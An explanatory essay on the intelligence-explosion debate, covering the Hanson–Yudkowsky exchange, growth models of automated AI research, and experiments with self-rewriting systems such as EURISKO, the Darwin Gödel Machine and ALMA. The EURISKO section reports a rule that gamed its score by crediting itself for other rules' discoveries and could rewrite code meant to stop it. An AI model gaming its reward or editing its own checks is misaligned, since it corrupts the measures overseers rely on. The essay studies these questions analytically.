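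Yudkowsky had a smaller increase in mind. He expected people to spend some years bringing the AI to a critical point. It would then need to become between a hundred and a million times as capable to develop nanotechnology, with more gains to follow. Reaching nanotechnology would take only 7 to 20 doublings, so Hanson's twenty insights would be enough. How many insights are needed depends on whether an AI must outproduce the whole world or only reach one decisive technology first. Some of the increase could also come from running more copies of the AI, which requires hardware rather than insight. Still, Hanson was right to ask for evidence that so many powerful insights could be found in quick succession, and Yudkowsky had little to offer.

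### Whether one project would race ahead

Hanson expected new ideas to leak, and he thought the advantage of being first had shrunk because information had become harder to contain. Chimpanzees could learn almost nothing from humans, but people who had not invented farming could still take it up, and industry spread more evenly still. He applied this argument to whole-brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer), the kind of machine intelligence he understood best. He found it hard to see how the leading project could be much more than a year ahead.

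Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts to the debate, replied that a year might be enough. A government could copy a few loyal experts millions of times, run the copies at high speed and keep the project secret. Armies and companies keep some secrets for years. Hanson answered that projects seeking profit would choose people for skill rather than loyalty, and that the copies would quarrel, as twins do.

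For AI, Yudkowsky argued that differences in design would stop projects from sharing much. If two AIs separately form a concept of an apple when they first see one, their later thoughts about apples are in effect in different languages. He thought this would make it hard to trade knowledge even between two copies of the same program, and far harder between AIs with different architectures. Changes to an AI's code would be just as hard to transfer, so each AI would keep the benefits of its improvements to itself.

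He also doubted that an AI could match people in one demanding field, such as biological research, without being able to learn many others. He compared such an AI to an economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs. He thought most of what is needed for one field or product would also serve for others.

He therefore added a third outcome to the two his view already ruled out (a stall at the human level and a smooth rise past it). The third was Hanson's scenario as he understood it, though he admitted he might have misread it. In it, many specialised AIs trade knowledge and skills, and the whole economy improves together, although no single AI could do this alone. Even if this happened, he thought people would be left behind, because nobody could install the improvements in a human brain.

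Hanson replied that new technologies often begin with many incompatible designs. As people use these technologies, they learn what works, and most makers settle on similar designs. Researchers in 2008 had little reason to make their systems compatible, but companies with customers would have a reason to.

*Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, by Ben Hoffman, shows what each side must assume. Hoffman supposes that an AI can either improve its own software, S, or earn money to buy hardware, H, and wants to maximize SᵅHᵝ, where α and β express how much software and hardware matter. If it can buy hardware but not software, it should spend a share α/(α + β) of its effort on improving its software and the rest on earning money. When the two matter equally, even an AI that could rewrite itself should spend half its effort earning money from the rest of the economy.

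One project can still win in this model if it keeps its software secret. If projects share or license their algorithms, anyone with enough money can build an AI as good as the best, and a single winner becomes unlikely. The dispute about locality therefore depends on how much of the progress comes from secrets and how long they last.

Hanson returned to this point in 2023. *What are reasonable AI fears* quotes him as saying that very large sudden advances, technologies that improve many abilities, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long are all rare. If each had a one in ten chance and they were independent, all three would occur together one time in a thousand. A reader replied that the first two probably go together, because an AI that can improve itself would also be likely to advance suddenly. That makes the combination less improbable than this calculation suggests.

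### How the predictions turned out

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an essay written about fifteen years after the debate began, compares their predictions by how much later events would have surprised each man's followers. It concludes that Hanson did slightly better overall, although the result depends on how much weight each topic gets. One commenter suspected that Hanson would not have accepted some of the predictions the essay attributes to him. The table covers most of the same topics and several others from the debate, all assessed against the state of AI in late 2026.

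| Prediction | Made by | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entering facts by hand is a promising route to AI | Hanson | Wrong |
| Brain emulation is slightly more likely than AI to come first | Hanson | Wrong |
| AI designs will become more alike | Hanson | Right |
| AI will need to inherit a great deal of human knowledge | Hanson | Right |
| Raw data and the right architecture will not be enough for human-level AI | Hanson | Mostly wrong |
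| AIs will find it hard to share what they have learned | Yudkowsky | Mostly wrong |
| Improvements will stay inside the project that makes them | Yudkowsky | Mostly wrong |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Yudkowsky | Wrong so far |
| An AI with human skill in one demanding field will be able to learn many | Yudkowsky | Mostly right |

Hanson was most clearly wrong about Cyc, a project to build AI by entering millions of facts by hand. The project contributed nothing to today's leading systems. Cyc's founder, Douglas Lenat, had concluded from his earlier program EURISKO that AIs learned slowly because they knew so little. Hanson found this plausible and praised the size of Cyc's collection. Yudkowsky dismissed nearly all of it as fake knowledge, because the program had nothing to connect its strings of symbols with the world.

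Lenat and Hanson were nevertheless right that AI needed a huge amount of content. In 2008 Hanson said that an AI would have to inherit large parts of what humanity already knew, and he called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence. Language models do inherit that knowledge, but they get it from raw data, because a fairly simple architecture can absorb it from human writing without anyone entering facts by hand.

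Yudkowsky expected more from insight than Hanson did. In 2008 he wrote that intelligence was mostly a matter of architecture, which was mostly a matter of deep insights. He also listed several ways people hoped to build AI without understanding intelligence. He conceded that copying the brain or simulating evolution would eventually work, but did not say the same of running the best available neural networks on a computer as powerful as the brain, which is much closer to what succeeded.

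Computing power also mattered more than Yudkowsky expected. As *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* recounts, deep learning took off in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network whose makers used graphics chips to make it much larger. The computing power used to train AI systems then doubled about every six months until 2020, a roughly 65,000-fold increase. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as clever as a human's could run on an ordinary desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. An undiscovered design may still make this possible, but developers reached today's abilities with far more hardware.

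Hanson's prediction that projects would share their advances has held up best. Google researchers published the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, in 2017, and their rivals built on it. The transformer was a sudden advance with very wide uses, but it gave Google no lasting lead because the company did not keep it secret. Developers can also adapt a language model to handle images, or use what one network has learned as the starting point for another. Averaging the internal numbers of two variants of the same network can even produce a working combination.

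Distillation, which means training one model on the output of another, works even when the two have different designs. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used its R1 model to train smaller models built by Alibaba and Meta. Yudkowsky thought creating a language for different AIs to exchange knowledge would take an immense amount of work, but ordinary human language turned out to be good enough. He had a point about the difficulty of exchanging raw thoughts, since the internal numbers of two separately trained networks usually don't match.

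He was more nearly right about generality. The same model can now write software, discuss law and help with biology, which does not look like the economy of specialised AIs he attributed to Hanson. Exceptions include programs that only predict protein shapes. The third outcome he ruled out has therefore partly come about. The leading systems are mostly generalists, but knowledge and methods spread widely among the companies that build them.

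No project has yet pulled far ahead of the others. In late 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and only some months behind. This is much closer to what Hanson expected than to one AI suddenly surpassing all others. However, companies now keep many of their methods secret, and the leading ones have stronger models than they release, so the real gaps may be larger than those between public models.

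Gaps of this length would also matter more if progress sped up. A six-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every year, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. In 2008 Hanson identified the key issue as the short timescale of Yudkowsky's scenario compared with the usual leads between teams. Faster research might help rivals catch up sooner, but they can't distil a model if its owner never lets them use it.

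## The view that the explosion would run through automated AI research

Most people who now expect an intelligence explosion think it would start in a company's laboratory, with AI systems automating AI research, and not with a single program rewriting its own code. A company could use its best model for this work without releasing it. AI systems would take over the jobs of the company's researchers and engineers, and the models they built would then do those jobs better or more cheaply. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) splits this loop into two parts: better AI systems enlarge the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems.

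### A workforce that grows with its own results

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make a detailed case for this view in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They suppose that AI can do every task in AI research but that the supply of computer chips has stopped growing, so all further progress would have to come from software. They count network design, training methods, training data, and the programs that let a model use tools or work in a team as software. They hold hardware fixed because sceptics often point out that better chips take a long time to design and manufacture. If software alone could sustain an explosion, those delays would not prevent it.

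Their argument starts from the fact that training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. They estimated in 2025 that a company able to train such a model could use the same chips to run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. They expected this to rise to many millions of copies within a few years. If each copy matched a top researcher, the copies would far exceed the human workforce, since perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worldwide were working on AI software, most of them not on the leading systems.

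The first fully automated researchers might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson expect them to become more efficient quickly, because the computing power that AI software needs to do the same work has been halving about every six months. They guess that the extra labour would shorten the halving time to a month or two.

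Progress could still slow down after that. They illustrate this with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the doublings instead take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Each doubling then takes three quarters as long as the one before, so an infinite number of them would fit into eight months.

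In both cases, each doubling takes more papers than the last. But the workforce also doubles each time, so progress speeds up as long as the number of papers needed rises by less than a factor of two.

### DeepMind's three routes

The imaginary papers could contain any kind of progress. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), distinguishes three ways AI systems could improve later ones and compares each to something that made humans more capable.

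In the first route, which they call genetic, AI systems write better code and designs for their successors, including network architectures, training algorithms and chips. This route is the closest to what Yudkowsky had in mind. They think it could matter far more for AI than genetic change has for people since *Homo sapiens* appeared, because developers or AIs can revise an AI's design quickly, whereas human genes change slowly.

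The memetic route works through data, as human culture does. A proof, a software tool or a page of notes can save a later system from repeating the same work. A model can also work on a hard problem for a long time, and its developers can then train the next model on the answer to solve similar problems faster. AlphaZero improved this way without a change to its design.

In the cooperative route, many agents divide the work and specialise, much as Einstein could develop general relativity because other people grew his food. Specialists use fewer resources to do the same work, so a group can use the savings to add more agents, who can specialise further. This route has the least evidence behind it. Most groups of AI agents today are copies of one general-purpose model with different instructions, and they gain more from working in parallel than from specialising. Genewein and colleagues leave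 open whether specialisation will become important.

Some older objections apply less strongly to automated research, because the AIs doing it could share ideas and cooperate. Baum thought that culture accounted for most of the gap between humans and apes. If so, an AI that improved only its algorithms might gain little, but a laboratory full of AIs could also accumulate a culture. Chollet and Chiang argued that civilisations improve themselves and individuals do not, but an automated laboratory would be more like a small civilisation than an individual.

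Genewein and colleagues think a feedback loop in automated AI research could run away, fizzle out quickly or do anything in between. They find it plausible that AIs would speed up research even if they were no better at it than people, because there could be so many of them and they could work so fast. But the AIs would still have to wait for the results of their experiments.

### Whether people must keep choosing the problems

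Favaro and Clark, writing for Anthropic, say that AI already does much of the company's engineering, but that people are still better at deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Researchers call this ability research taste. A critic could argue that it matters most, and that an AI without it will remain only a capable assistant.

Favaro and Clark answer that AI rarely advances through brilliant ideas. Inventions like the transformer arrive years apart, and in between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. AI is good at this kind of work. They also suspect that models will eventually acquire taste, just as they acquired the ability to explain why a joke is funny.

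Favaro and Clark go further and claim that progress would keep compounding even if AI never acquired research taste, since each person could direct far more work. That would hold only if the human share of the work kept shrinking. Suppose that choosing directions makes up 5 per cent of the work and that AI does the other 95 per cent instantly. Research then goes twenty times as fast, which is an enormous gain but happens only once. Making the AI still better adds nothing, because people are doing all the work that still takes time. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Favaro and Clark cite it themselves, and report that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

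Favaro and Clark think AI companies are probably heading for a period in which AI does most of the work while people set the direction and judge the results. Their definition of recursive self-improvement applies only to a later stage, in which AI builds its own successors and the pace depends on computing power and how fast AI finds more efficient methods.

### Deriving the condition for runaway growth

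Economists had an equation for the race between a growing workforce and increasingly scarce ideas long before anyone applied it to AI. Charles Jones published it in 1995, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how recent writers have adapted it. Jones's equation is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

Here A is the level of technology, which for AI means the efficiency of the software. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that reflects how productive each one is.

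The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work or spending time coordinating. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 52 per cent, since 2^0.6 is about 1.52.

The exponent β (beta) is greater than 0 and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, technology's percentage growth rate falls by about 29 per cent by the time technology has doubled. The growth rate falls more slowly with a smaller β and faster with a larger one, but it always falls, so a constant number of human researchers can never sustain exponential growth. In Jones's account, technology kept growing exponentially because it allowed the population to grow, which supplied more researchers.

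Now suppose that all the researchers are AIs. Their number depends on the computing power available, C, and on how efficiently the software uses it:

L = C × A.

Twice the efficiency means twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β).

If computing power is constant, δC^λ is constant too, so the growth of A varies only with A. This is the power-law growth behind the keyhole claim, with an exponent of 1 + λ − β. Growth runs away if the exponent is above 1, which happens when λ is greater than β. The benefit of the extra researchers then outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

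The table shows the case where λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient, and twenty about a million times.

| β | Exponent on A | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 7 per cent shorter | 45 months | 67 months |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | Equally long | 60 months | 120 months |
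| 0.7 | 0.9 | 7 per cent longer | 84 months | 251 months |

Efficiency reaches infinity after about 90 months with β at 0.5, but keeps growing forever at a falling percentage rate with β at 0.7. Yet the first ten doublings take less than twice as long with β at 0.7. Over those doublings, the starting pace can matter more than the exponent. If the first doubling took one month instead of six, all ten would take only 14 months even with β at 0.7.

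Eth and Davidson make a similar point with an example in which each doubling of software capability takes 35 per cent longer than the last. If the first takes a month, software still becomes about thirty times as capable in a little under a year. They measure returns by how many times software capability doubles when the total research done on it doubles. In Jones's notation this is λ/β, so their condition for an explosion, a value above 1, means that λ is greater than β.

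The derivation also assumes that a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds 1 per cent to the research workforce. Cunningham and colleagues relax this assumption by adding up the strengths of two feedback loops. In the first, existing progress affects how easy further progress is, with a strength of 1 − β in Jones's equation. In the second, efficiency makes AI more capable, and more capable AI does more research. The strength of the second loop is the product of two elasticities (an elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent). Growth accelerates by itself if the two strengths add up to more than 1.

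With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 again, the total is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 if efficiency and useful labour rise at the same rate. But if a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds only half a per cent to useful labour, perhaps because some tasks still need people, the total falls to 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, and growth slows even though λ is still greater than β.

### More labour or more intelligence

A stands for efficiency in this model, so when A grows explosively, so does the number of AI researchers, but each stays as clever as before. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and says nobody has yet filled the gap of "actually modelling an intelligence explosion". *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) likewise criticises models of this type for ignoring the difference between doing the same work more efficiently and becoming capable of new work.

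Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound, because the AIs could also work on becoming more intelligent at any point, and the best plan would presumably involve both. This is reasonable if the AIs can already do every part of the research. If some part is beyond them, more copies may not help, just as more chimpanzees would not produce an AI.

Leaving intelligence out also makes the argument easier to defend. The labour model assumes only that more researchers of equal ability will get more done. This is a much more ordinary assumption than the proportionality thesis, which Chalmers needed and which had little direct evidence.

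However, this view reaches a weaker conclusion than Good's, because a billion AI researchers of human ability are not obviously an ultraintelligent machine. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence differently, as something more capable than large organisations of people. They think millions or billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person, would be hard to exclude from this definition.

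Eth and Davidson try to count both efficiency gains and new abilities. In their model, a new ability counts as a doubling of the software if it raises AI's total cognitive output as much as doubling its efficiency would. That works if enough ordinary researchers can always match a more brilliant one. They probably can for most debugging and testing, but it is much less clear that they could for a discovery such as general relativity.

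### Fast growth without a jump

The research loop could also begin long before AI can do all the research. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, became the best-known defender of gradual growth after Hanson, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make than the thing itself. He reasoned that if many people are trying to build an extremely intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly less intelligent one first, and that AI would already transform the world and make the economy grow almost as fast as the more intelligent one would. He therefore expected continuous acceleration across the economy or a large firm rather than a breakthrough by a small group.

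Christiano called this a slow takeoff, but it would be slow only compared with a fast takeoff. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he proposed that a takeoff is slow if the economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles in any single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19 per cent a year, whereas the world economy now grows by about 3 per cent. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* adds that powerful AI might arrive sooner in a slow takeoff, because weaker AI would already be speeding up progress.

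Davidson drew the same distinction between smooth growth and slow growth in an earlier forecast. He expected about three years between AI that could do 20 per cent of jobs, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could do all of them. He expected AI far better than people within another year. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this growth to the slopes of Mount Everest, which are continuous but steep.

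Jones's equation supports Christiano on this point. When λ is greater than β, growth is smooth at every moment before it reaches infinity, so showing that progress will be continuous doesn't rule out an explosion.

His claim that a slightly worse AI is almost as useful is harder to apply to research. If the automated tasks take no time and people do the rest at their usual speed, automating 90 per cent of the work makes research ten times as fast, and automating 99 per cent makes it a hundred times as fast. Automating the last few tasks could therefore speed up research very sharply, even if AI learned them one at a time. People would have warning, because research would already be much faster than before, but they might have little time to respond.

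### What remains of the 2008 argument

A laboratory that trains successors doesn't need the separate parts that Yudkowsky's AI relied on, or a safe way to change a running system. It can also leave much unchanged. In the labour model, the chips and each researcher's ability stay the same, whereas Yudkowsky wanted every part of the system that does the optimising to be open to change.

The loop still requires someone or something to tell better designs from worse ones. The gains must also extend to AI research, so a successor that improved only at writing poetry would contribute nothing. A successor no smarter than its predecessor would still contribute a lot if it ran on half as many chips. The 2008 argument gave such savings a much smaller role.

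But the newer argument depends on three assumptions that Yudkowsky's did not. AI has to be able to do all of the research, or a share that keeps rising towards all of it. The company needs enough chips to run both the AI researchers and their experiments. The extra labour also has to more than make up for new ideas getting harder to find.

Researchers can start measuring these things before AI research is automated, which is an advantage over arguments from the evolution of the brain. The newer argument also doesn't depend on a single AI leaving all others behind within hours. Eth and Davidson think an explosion could produce dramatically more advanced systems within months, and several companies could be automating their AI research at the same time.

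### Who or what improves itself

It is odd to call an AI self-improving if a company's staff choose the goals, buy the chips and decide which model to train next. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks "what, precisely, is the 'self'" in recursive self-improvement, and argues that the answer depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. He also argues that every automated loop needs some signal to replace human judgement.

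Such signals are easy to find for some tasks. A program either passes its tests or fails them, and developers have made models much better at coding and mathematics by rewarding answers that a computer can check. Salvaggio accepts that these gains are real but doubts that they extend to the harder-to-check work an AI would need to do to keep improving itself. He also compares a closed loop to a microphone placed too near its own loudspeaker, where the sound feeds back until it turns into noise. Agents that are all copies of one model may similarly converge on the same ideas unless something outside the loop adds variety.

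He supports this with a study from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and had human researchers grade the results. The agents could do the engineering but failed badly at the research. They did not use feedback well, and they persisted with approaches that had plainly failed.

The "self" in "self-improvement" can be the model, the company or the whole industry. Genewein and colleagues use the word only to mean that the output of a process feeds back into the same process, and they would be equally happy with "auto-improvement". Cunningham and colleagues' test for self-sustaining acceleration is whether progress would keep speeding up without more people, computing power or other outside inputs. The test therefore works whatever the "self" is, and people can remain part of the loop.

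DeepMind's researchers partly agree with Salvaggio's more serious point, about signals. They call the lack of good ways to evaluate increasingly capable systems one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement. They also cite evidence that models get worse when developers repeatedly train them on their own unfiltered output. But a laboratory need not be as closed as a microphone and a loudspeaker. Its experiments produce results nobody knew in advance, and it can use extra computing power to search for better answers, then train the next model only on those that pass a check.

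In an April 2026 project that illustrates both sides, Anthropic had AI agents study how well a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weaker model's own performance and the best the stronger model could do. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work and designed all the experiments themselves. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. As Salvaggio would expect, the agents did very well once someone had given them a score to raise.

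People could keep supplying such scores without stopping the loop, as long as the work did not grow as the AI improved. If each generation were harder to evaluate than the last, the company would need more and more human judges, and the acceleration would no longer sustain itself.

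## What has happened when AI systems rewrite their own code and memory

Since about 1980, researchers have built programs that rewrite parts of themselves, though nobody has yet built a laboratory that runs itself. These programs test the premises of the 2008 argument on a small scale. They provide fairly good evidence that an AI can recognise and install a better version of one of its parts. It is much harder to show that the change makes the AI better at finding the next improvement, and few experiments have tested this.

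### EURISKO and its protected core

Douglas Lenat's EURISKO used rules of thumb, such as looking at extreme cases of any concept that seems interesting. It stored these rules in the same form as the concepts they applied to, so a rule could change other rules, including rules for changing rules. Each rule had a numerical worth, which rose when the rule led to something useful.

In 1981 EURISKO designed a fleet of ships that won a national tournament of the war game *Traveller*, and the program won again the next year after the organisers changed the rules. Lenat checked its results each morning and steered the next run, and he gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the first victory. The tournaments measured how good the ships were, but not whether EURISKO had become better at improving its own rules.

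One of EURISKO's new rules soon reached almost the highest possible worth. Lenat found that whenever another rule made a valuable discovery, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. The rules could edit any code he wrote to stop them, so he eventually added a small core of code that the rest of the program couldn't change.

The program eventually ran out of useful changes. Lenat and his colleague John Seely Brown attributed this partly to its method, which was to make small edits to the text of a rule. Lenat's earlier program AM had found mathematical concepts this way, because short pieces of code in the language Lisp often correspond to something meaningful in mathematics. Rules of thumb took much more code, and most small edits turned them into nonsense. Lenat had to design a new notation in which small edits made sense, so a person did the most important redesign. Language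 models have largely removed this obstacle because they can make sensible changes to long programs.

### The Gödel machine and the difficulty of proof

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite its own code. It has a goal, a set of axioms describing its hardware, code and surroundings, and a proof searcher that works through possible proofs one after another. It may rewrite any of its code, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that switching to the new code now would bring a higher expected score than continuing with the old code.

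If the machine kept its old code, it would go on looking for better changes, so the proof also shows that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber concluded that every change the machine makes is the best one available, given its axioms. A single proof covers how a change affects all later changes, so the machine doesn't need a separate level to supervise its self-improvement.

Such proofs are almost impossible to find for real AI systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a coding agent that might benefit from a tool for running tests. Whether the tool helps depends on the underlying language model's training and the agent's tasks, and a tool that suits one set-up may confuse the agent in another. Zhang and colleagues also prove, in their paper on introspection, that no general procedure can decide whether a rewrite is an improvement.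 A Gödel machine could still prove that some changes are worthwhile, but it would have to pass up good changes whose benefit it couldn't prove.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff identified a further difficulty. Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It designs a successor that follows the same rule but finds proofs faster. The AI can't check all of the successor's future actions in advance, because that would mean doing all of the successor's thinking. Instead, it needs a general guarantee that whatever T proves safe really is safe.

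A theorem published by Martin Löb in 1955 rules this out. If T can prove the statement "if T proves P, then P is true", then T can already prove P. So if T could prove this statement for every P, it could prove anything, including 0 = 1, and would be inconsistent. An AI that reasons in a consistent T therefore can't prove in general that the conclusions of a successor using the same T will be true.

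The AI can still approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that T₀'s proofs are reliable, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An AI that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, which can approve one that uses T₉₈. After a hundred rounds the AI uses T₀ and can't approve anything further. Each AI in this series can also prove slightly less than its maker could, even though the goal is self-improvement. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found some technical ways around the obstacle but did not consider any of them a full solution.

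The obstacle matters only if an AI requires proof. People trust colleagues who reason as they do without proving that human reasoning is sound, and an AI could likewise rely on evidence. All the self-rewriting systems researchers have built with language models do this by testing each change and keeping it if it works.

### Testing changes instead of proving them

One of the first such systems was STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues built in 2023. It starts with a short program, the improver, which prompts a language model to write several better versions of some code, tests them and returns the best. STOP then runs the improver on its own code and rates each new improver by how well it improves other programs. It never changes the language model, and the results depended on which model it used. The rewritten improvers did better on average with GPT-4, and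 some used established search methods such as genetic algorithms, but they got worse with the weaker GPT-3.5.

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies this approach to a complete coding agent. The first version is a language model with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. It reads the records of its own failures, chooses a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system tests the new version on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well. It keeps every version that can still run and edit code, even if its score has fallen, because a poor version may lead to a good one later. The system is most likely to build the next version from one with a high score and few descendants.

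Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks the agent solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, which uses problems from real software projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The agent had written itself better tools for editing and for handling long inputs. In a comparison run, the original agent wrote all the changes, and the results were worse. This suggests that the improved agents were also better at improving agents, as one would expect when self-improvement is a programming task. However, the first version was deliberately basic, so some of the gain came from adding features that human engineers already knew how to build.

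Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, improves other programs rather than its own code. Gemini models propose changes to a program, and an automatic test scores them. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method people had used since 1969. It also sped up a calculation used in training Gemini, which cut the training time by about 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so this completed a loop, but a weak one, because slightly faster training does not by itself make the next Gemini better at finding improvements.

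Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, experimented in 2026 with agents that run training research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes his method as the simplest kind of automated search. An agent repeatedly edits one piece of code, tests the result and keeps each edit that improves the score. This automates part of a researcher's work, but the agent itself does not change.

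### An AI that designs memories for another AI

Yudkowsky's main example in 2008 was an AI that writes a better memory algorithm and then uses it to remember. *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs* (Xiong, Hu and Clune, 2026) describes the closest real experiment, a system called ALMA that designs memories automatically. A language model keeps nothing from one task to the next unless a separate program stores information and shows it to the model again. Engineers usually write this program by hand, but in ALMA, GPT-5 writes it.

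Each memory is a Python program with two main functions. One selects what to store after a task, and the other selects what to retrieve before a task. Apart from that, GPT-5 can design almost anything, such as a database of room layouts that feeds into a list of strategies. A separate agent, using the much smaller model GPT-5-nano, plays the games that test the memories.

Every design goes through the same test, in which the agent first plays half of the tasks without a memory and the new program stores what it can learn from the records. The agent then plays the other half with the memory, and its success rate becomes the design's score. Because the agent never changes, a higher score must come from the memory or from luck. This clearly answers Finney's question of what "better" means, but only for one game at a time.

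ALMA keeps all its designs and picks up to five of them at each step. For each one, GPT-5 reads the code, the score and a sample of the game records, then plans and writes a new version. If the new version crashes in a trial run, GPT-5 gets up to three attempts to repair it. ALMA gives high-scoring designs more weight when choosing, but it reduces a design's weight with each use, to half the original after one use, a third after two, and so on. This steers the search toward designs it has used less. The search ran for 11 steps and produced 43 designs.

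Xiong and colleagues then tested the best design for each game on new tasks, using both GPT-5-nano and the more capable GPT-5-mini. The table compares ALMA's success rates, in per cent, with those of the best of four human-designed memories. In the bottom row, the human-designed figure is the average for the single design that did best overall.

| Game | Nano, no memory | Nano, human design | Nano, ALMA | Mini, no memory | Mini, human design | Mini, ALMA |
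|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 2.9 | 7.6 | 12.4 | 67.6 | 80.0 | 87.1 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 5.4 | 5.3 | 6.2 | 60.5 | 68.8 | 75.0 |
| Baba Is AI (puzzles with changeable rules) | 9.5 | 19.0 | 19.0 | 21.4 | 38.0 | 33.3 |
| MiniHack (dungeon exploration) | 6.7 | 9.8 | 11.7 | 15.0 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| Average | 6.1 | 8.6 | 12.3 | 41.1 | 48.6 | 53.9 |

On average, the memories GPT-5 designed clearly beat those designed by people. On Baba Is AI, though, ALMA tied with a human design when the agent used GPT-5-nano and lost to one when it used GPT-5-mini. With GPT-5-nano, the gain on TextWorld is also too small to distinguish from chance. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the memories help stronger agents more, because GPT-5-mini gained more percentage points than GPT-5-nano. But GPT-5-nano's proportional gain was larger, since its success rate doubled while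 GPT-5-mini's rose by about a third.

The best memory design depended on the task, as one would expect from Finney's worry about trade-offs. In the household and adventure games, the best designs mostly stored details such as where objects were, while in the puzzle and dungeon games they stored general strategies. Some changes helped only later. In Baba Is AI, GPT-5 added ways of checking objects' properties that did not raise the score immediately but became part of the best design. When ALMA always built on the highest-scoring design instead, the final memory for ALFWorld was about as good with GPT-5-nano but ten points worse with GPT-5-mini.

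### Whether the designer uses the memory it designs

GPT-5 never uses these memories itself. It relies on an archive of earlier designs to create new ones, and people wrote the rules that decide which earlier designs it sees. A better memory lets the game-playing agent remember more, but GPT-5 goes on designing as before. In Yudkowsky's terms, it is in the same position as the AI that writes a chess program.

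ALMA therefore supports the earlier steps of the 2008 argument but doesn't test the last ones. It shows that an AI can work on memory separately from the rest of an agent, recognise a better version and install it without breaking the agent. People helped create this separation by specifying the two functions through which the memory and the agent communicate. ALMA doesn't show that a better memory would help a designer find an even better one. The designer stayed the same throughout, so any difference between the gains from earlier and later steps would reflect how many good designs were left to find.

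One could make the process recursive by giving GPT-5 a memory it designed, then compare its next 43 designs with those it produces without a memory. This might not help much, because a memory specialised for tracking where mugs are kept is no use for writing Python. GPT-5 would probably have to design a memory specifically for designing memories. Xiong and colleagues say they could not yet demonstrate a system that learns both the memory and the agent.

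Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, extended the Darwin Gödel Machine by letting the part that writes the changes rewrite itself as well. Among other things, that part added a persistent memory and a way to track how well earlier versions had done, then used both to produce later versions. This is much more like the 2008 example, because the part that designs new versions relies on a memory it designed itself.

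### Better agents and better improvers

The survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes better agents from better improvers, where an improver is whatever proposes, tests and selects changes. An unchanged improver can keep producing better agents for many rounds, so rising scores don't show that the improver itself has changed. To find out whether one improver is better than another, researchers have to give both the same starting agent and the same budget, then compare the gains.

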